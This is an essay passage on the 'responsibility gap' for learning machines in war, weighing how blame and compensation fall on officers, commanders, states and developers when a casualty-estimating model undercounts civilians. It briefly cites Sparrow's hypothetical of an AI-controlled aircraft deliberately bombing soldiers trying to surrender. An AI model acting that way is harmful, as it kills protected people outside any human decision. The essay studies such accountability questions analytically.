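The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. A manufacturer specifies what a product will do, and a user who operates it on those terms accepts the consequences. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division works because each controlled a different part of what happened.

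Machines that keep learning complicate this division of responsibility. Matthias imagines lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower and one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts' settings had changed since it installed them, and the building's owner could not have predicted it either.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. In Sparrow's example, an aircraft under the control of an AI deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Put together, the two papers' reasoning runs roughly as follows:

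1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control what a learning system will do, including its makers and users.
3. So it is unfair to blame the makers or users for some of the harm it causes.
4. The system cannot deserve blame either, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
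5. For some harms, therefore, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Sparrow argues that fighting justly requires someone who can answer for the deaths, and that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who that is and what the reasons were. He concludes that using autonomous weapons in battle is unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too immature to take the blame.

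Matthias and Sparrow both accept that harm can be nobody's fault without there being a responsibility gap. Matthias gives the example of a remote-controlled Mars vehicle lost in a sandstorm. Sparrow accepts that nobody may be to blame for individual deaths in war, and objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Thirty unexpected deaths in one strike are therefore not enough to prove the argument.

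### Does the argument apply to advice?

The part about control mostly fails when software only advises. The officer in the example could have refused, waited a day or asked for a drone. Sparrow accepted that human approval avoids the problem "in the short-to-medium term", but he expected armed forces to abandon it as combat became faster. Blanchard and Bruun similarly say that the main concern with an autonomous weapon is whether users can foresee what it will do once activated, while with a decision-support system it is whether users rely too much on the output. They also warn that an operator who passively approves every recommendation is in effect using an autonomous weapon.

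The part about knowledge is harder to dismiss. Sparrow discusses a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to label other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if a label is wrong. Matthias argues that nobody can supervise a machine that has better information than the supervisor. He rejects having an expert check the results of a cancer-diagnosis program, because the program is meant for places that have no expert. The officer is in much the same position, because the model is needed only when nobody can count the people in the street.

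Commanders relied on figures they could not check long before AI. General Terry, who approved the Hawija target, did not himself count the people asleep in the industrial zone. But investigators can ask a human estimator how he or she reached a figure, and can blame the estimator if the work was careless. Replacing the estimator with a model removes one person who might have been at fault. If the model is also opaque, investigators may be unable to tell whether an error was bad luck or happened because somebody skipped a test. Somebody may still be responsible in such a case, even if investigators lack the evidence to show it. Better records and testing can reduce that lack of evidence.

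The argument also assumes that the software is hard to predict. Anyone who saw the formula behind the Israeli army's occupancy model in Gaza could work out that it would fail if relatives moved in together, and American officers warned repeatedly that the model was inaccurate. A case like that leaves no responsibility gap, because people could have known about the fault and kept using the model.

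### The thirty deaths in law

In this example, the officer's state has joined both Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute and is at war with another state, so a disproportionate attack can be a war crime. The table changes one fact at a time.

| What changes | Officer's criminal liability | Superior's command responsibility | State responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | None, because the officer expected two deaths | None, because no subordinate committed a crime | Probably none, unless someone else in the state knew of a fault |
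| The officer knows that 1 estimate in 20 is far too low | Almost certainly none | None | Possible, if a further check was feasible |
| The officer dismisses a warning that families have moved in | Only if the officer realised how many would probably die | Only if the officer committed a crime | Likely |
| The officer has two minutes and no time to check | None | None | Depends on why there was so little time |

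In the original example, the state may be responsible even though the officer is innocent. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that whatever a state's organs do counts as the state's conduct, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. The testing office is part of the state too. If it had found that the model undercounts people at night and told nobody, the officer would have had no reason to doubt the figure, but the state would have failed to take an obvious precaution.

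A known error rate changes what the officer should expect. Suppose that in 1 case out of 20 a strike with an estimate of two deaths really kills thirty. The average is then

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4 deaths,

with a small chance of a disaster. An officer who weighs only the two deaths on the screen is making a mistake but not committing a crime, since a chance of 1 in 20 is not knowledge that thirty people will die. Even the Yugoslavia tribunal, whose standard was looser than the Rome Statute's, refused to convict commanders for ordering crimes merely because they knew of some risk, however low. It said so in 2004 in the appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. If 19 estimates in 20 were too low, the officer would be close to certain of the outcome and could be guilty.

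People can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not have known how it would turn out. Gunners know roughly how often shells land off target, and it is fair to blame a gunner who takes that risk by firing near a school for no good reason. Matthias therefore seems wrong to think that error rates are no help in assigning responsibility because they leave the outcome of any single case uncertain.

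If the officer dismissed a warning, responsibility depends largely on what he or she believed. An officer who read the message, believed it and attacked anyway knew about the families, and the figure on the screen is no defence. An officer who skimmed it and still expected two deaths was careless, but the Rome Statute does not punish carelessness. The hardest case is an officer who suspected that the warning was right and chose not to find out, because lawyers disagree over whether deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge under the statute. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, notes that war crimes have usually covered reckless as well as intentional acts, so a different court might convict this officer.

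Even if the officer committed a crime, lawyers could dispute whether the superior knew enough to be liable. According to Malik and colleagues, the judges in the Blaškić appeal rejected negligence as a basis for command responsibility and required that the superior had information that put him on notice of crimes. Knowing that a model sometimes fails does not put a superior on notice of crimes. The Rome Statute's "should have known" test is broader, but how it applies to software is unsettled.

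An officer with only two minutes to decide may have taken every feasible precaution. If time was short because enemy bombers were approaching, that probably excuses the state as well. It shouldn't excuse the state if headquarters had set a quota of a thousand targets for the day, because the state would then have caused the time pressure. Courts have largely not tested this argument.

One response to these acquittals would be to punish carelessness as a war crime, which has some precedent. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded enemies, and a few countries, including the Netherlands, allow negligent war crimes to be prosecuted in their own courts. Crootof opposes the idea because lethal accidents are so common in war that almost every commander would be a criminal, and the few prosecutions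 that went ahead would look political. This is a strong objection to giving such cases to international courts, but a weaker one to military discipline, which can end a career without labeling anyone a war criminal.

### The officer who relied on the model

The most direct reply to the gap argument is that the officer is responsible because the officer chose to rely on the tool. Sparrow acknowledges that armed forces already treat long-range artillery this way, with whoever gives the order to fire accepting the risk that a shell will miss. An officer who accepts the authority to approve strikes also accepts a duty to answer for them, including those that go wrong. US doctrine does not let a commander share the risk of a strike with the intelligence agency that checked the target, and there is even less reason to let a commander share it with a program.

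This is convincing if "responsible" means obliged to explain. Matthias distinguishes being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs from being a proper object of resentment or praise. The officer owes the families of the dead an explanation of what the target was and why two deaths seemed acceptable. That doesn't mean the officer deserves resentment or punishment, and on the original facts the officer deserves neither.

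The officer's choice may also be less free than it looks. The Pentagon has required every service to adopt Maven, so an American officer can hardly decline to use it. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, writes that people tend to adjust their judgement around the first number they see, even when later information supports a different one. A commander who sees the model's figure first may therefore never form an independent view. Dorsey also fears that commanders who follow recommendations for years will lose the skill to judge proportionality without them.

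Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people may blame someone who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The term fits the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of the Air France jet that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

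So far, the people closest to mistaken air strikes have usually escaped blame. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the strikes in Kabul or Baghuz, and German prosecutors closed their formal investigation of Georg Klein after about five weeks. Israel's dismissal of two officers over the World Central Kitchen strike is closer to the pattern Elish describes, but those officers had themselves misidentified the victims. There is little evidence yet that militaries punish officers to deflect blame from software.

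Her warning is more relevant to the laws that Congress is considering. A statute that made an officer responsible for every strike, but gave the officer no time, information or power to refuse, would set the officer up in advance as a scapegoat. A fair inquiry would therefore start with what the officer could have found out and done before the strike, and would blame the officer only for failing to do that.

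### The people who put the model into service

Senior officials may know much more about a model's errors than the officers who use it. Take the error rate of 1 in 20 again. An officer approving a single strike faces a 5 percent chance of a disaster. A general who orders officers to use the model for 100 similar strikes can be almost certain of one. If the errors are random, the probability of at least one disaster is

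1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent,

and the general should expect about five. The estimates for the 100 strikes would add up to 200 deaths, but the general should expect about 340.

The general is further from each strike but knows more about the overall harm. The general can also take steps the officer cannot, such as ordering more tests, raising every estimate by a set margin or banning the model's use at night. This is the best argument for placing responsibility on those who field a system or set its limits. Sparrow similarly argues that if a weapon's makers have disclosed that it may attack the wrong targets, the people who send it into battle anyway take over the responsibility.

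Criminal law deals badly with this kind of knowledge, because the general knows that about five of the hundred strikes will go wrong but not which ones. Crootof describes a proposal by the law professor Geoffrey Corn for "procurement responsibility", which would hold officials accountable for failures in the testing and legal review of weapons if the failures were objectively foreseeable. The proposal is directed at the right people, but under a rule like this the general should have a chance to argue that the alternative was worse. If human estimators make the same error in one case out of ten, adopting the model saves lives.

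One person rarely makes the whole decision. One office buys the model, a second tests it and a third supplies the population data, while a commander decides how low an estimate must be for a strike to go ahead. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this problem of many hands in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, none of them seems to have done enough to deserve the blame. Blanchard and Bruun expect decision-support systems to make this worse, because they can affect several stages of targeting and make it harder to reconstruct how a decision was made.

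Thompson argued for judging each official on his or her own contribution, and did not accept the involvement of others as an excuse in itself. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that can punish someone who had little to do with the decision, and blaming the whole organisation, because that lets every individual off. In the example, a tester who never tried the model on night-time data would be to blame for that omission, and an official who saw the gap in the tests and approved the model anyway would be to blame for the approval. Neither of them alone killed thirty people, but each can be fully at fault for a separate failure, so there is no need to divide one quantity of blame between them.

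### Is approving a system the same as deciding upon an attack?

The precautions in Additional Protocol I bind those who "plan or decide upon an attack". An official who approved the model in March did not decide upon a September attack on a radio station, and probably didn't plan it either, because nobody had chosen the target yet. Malik and colleagues, who study autonomous cyber weapons, observe that such a delay lets a commander deny knowing what a system later did.

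Responsibility for a strike depends partly on how much the approval to use the model decided in advance. An order that the model "may be used" decides almost nothing about particular strikes. An order to use it for every strike in one district this month determines where the estimates will come from. An order allowing officers to bomb any military target with an estimate below five, without further checks, leaves them little to decide except where to strike. Whoever issued that last order planned the resulting attacks in any ordinary sense of the word. They are also responsible under the view put forward at the Sanremo roundtable, that each duty falls on the people able to carry it out, because they could have required another check. The Israeli order of 7 October 2023 comes close to this kind of approval, though officers still had to judge whether each strike was proportionate.

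States have a separate duty under Article 36 of the Protocol to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them. That duty would apply directly to the approval in March, but lawyers disagree over whether it covers software that only advises.

### Developers and contractors

The developer may understand the model better than anyone in the army but is less likely than any of them to be held responsible for the deaths. The International Criminal Court can try individuals but not companies. It can convict an engineer of assisting a crime only if the engineer meant to facilitate it, and in the original example nobody committed a crime. Human Rights Watch (2015) similarly considered criminal punishment of the programmers and manufacturers of autonomous weapons unreasonable in most cases, because they might neither intend nor foresee what the weapon did.

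Victims who sue for damages face different obstacles. In an article by the Future of Life Institute, the philosopher Peter Asaro said that the US military could sue a supplier over a bad product, but that a person the weapon wrongly targeted would have "no real legal recourse". American case law mostly supports him. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis, the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992 because it held that federal law excludes wartime combat from ordinary liability. Later courts have disagreed about how far this reasoning protects contractors.

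The court therefore never had to decide whether the equipment was at fault. Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, but according to the West Point study of cadets, the crew rejected a correct identification. A trial against the companies might have established which account was true.

The US Supreme Court created another defence in 1988. A military contractor is not liable for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This rule is harder to apply to a learning model than to a helicopter hatch, because an army can specify how accurate the model must be on average but not what it will estimate for every street.

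Rethinking SLIC, a legal research site, discusses strict liability as a way to hold programmers and manufacturers responsible, since victims would not have to prove negligence or intent. Victims of a strike would still have to overcome the special legal protections for warfare, which apply regardless of how the software works.

Matthias's point about manuals provides a reasonable test for dividing blame between the developer and the army. If the developer warned that the model undercounts people at night and the army used it at night anyway, the army is at fault. If the developer found this in its own tests and said nothing, the officer relied on a false description and much of the blame belongs to the developer. After the Minab strike, Palantir stated that it was not responsible for the underlying data, which would be a good defence if Maven's users had known that beforehand. A developer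 could also abuse the test by listing two hundred possible faults, most of them remote, because nobody can act on a warning like that.

Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. He was talking about AI in general, but his point also applies to military software. Its developers are hard to hold liable mainly because of legal immunities and contract terms, both of which legislators can change.

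### Control that someone can trace

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent a responsibility gap by setting two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the "tracking" condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, an outcome must always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

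A model that estimates casualties meets the tracking condition only if its estimate rises when displaced families move into the area. A model that counts phones fails this condition when the network is down, regardless of who signed the form.

Tracing responsibility is difficult because understanding and authority often belong to different people. An engineer may know why the model undercounts civilians at night, while a general decides whether to use it, and the officer who approves the strike may have neither that knowledge nor that authority. An army could appoint an officer for each operation who understands the model, certifies that it works in local conditions and can withdraw it at any time. If the estimates were badly wrong, it would be fair to start with this officer when assigning responsibility. Elish's objection would be weaker because the officer would have had real control over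 the system.

The tracing condition is more useful before deployment than after something has gone wrong. If nobody in the chain both understands the model and has the power to withdraw it, the army should not use it to approve strikes. After a failure, "at least one human" is a modest requirement when dozens of people contributed, and an army could formally meet it by appointing someone expendable.

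### Payment without proof of fault

Finding the right person to blame would not compensate the families. Ronen's *Avoid or compensate* explains that under current international law, civilians who suffer incidental harm in a lawful attack must bear their losses themselves. Reisman's *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* (2013) cites treaty rules that oblige states to pay for violations, but the original example probably involved no violation.

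Even after a violation, victims may depend on their own government to claim for them. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay reparations for its war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judges regarded the injured people as the ultimate beneficiaries, but Abraham's *Frameworks for Accountability* says those people had no right to bring the case or receive the money directly.

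Crootof's solution in the 2016 article is an international law of "war torts", under which a state would be strictly liable for serious violations by its autonomous weapons. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, usually without any finding of criminal guilt. Strict liability means that the state would have to pay even if nobody had been careless. Crootof argues that carelessness is nearly impossible to prove when a complex system fails. Strict liability also affects how often a state uses a weapon, because each additional attack may cost it money, whereas under a negligence rule a state that takes proper care pays nothing however many attacks it carries out.

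The radio station strike would fall outside this first proposal, because a model that advises an officer is not an autonomous weapon. In a later article, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) proposes making states pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts. The thirty families would then have a claim in every row of the table, and nobody would need to work out why the model's estimate was two.

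States already make some payments of this kind voluntarily. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Vincennes victims without admitting fault, and paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. Crootof infers that states may object less to paying than to accepting moral blame. Germany's payments after Kunduz fit this inference, but the Dutch position on Hawija does not. The Dutch government accepts some responsibility for the consequences but still refuses individual compensation, which a voluntary system allows it to do.

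Abraham objects that Crootof copies peacetime tort law too closely and blurs the line between harm that the law of war permits and harm that it forbids. He thinks a state should owe reparations only if it broke the law of war. But permission to cause harm doesn't settle who should pay for it. A government may lawfully demolish a house to build a road and still owe the owner its value. Ronen has the more practical concern that a rule close to strict liability would probably disturb the existing balance of powers and interests in the law of war, so states might refuse to accept it.

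Another risk is that payment will replace blame. Crootof quotes the legal scholar John Coffee's remark that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". A rich state could come to treat thirty deaths as an expense. Crootof wants war torts to operate alongside prosecutions, so paying the families would not end an inquiry into whether the officer had ignored a warning. But a state might be under less pressure to hold that inquiry once it had paid them. The United States offered compensation within days of shooting down the Iranian airliner, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone for it.
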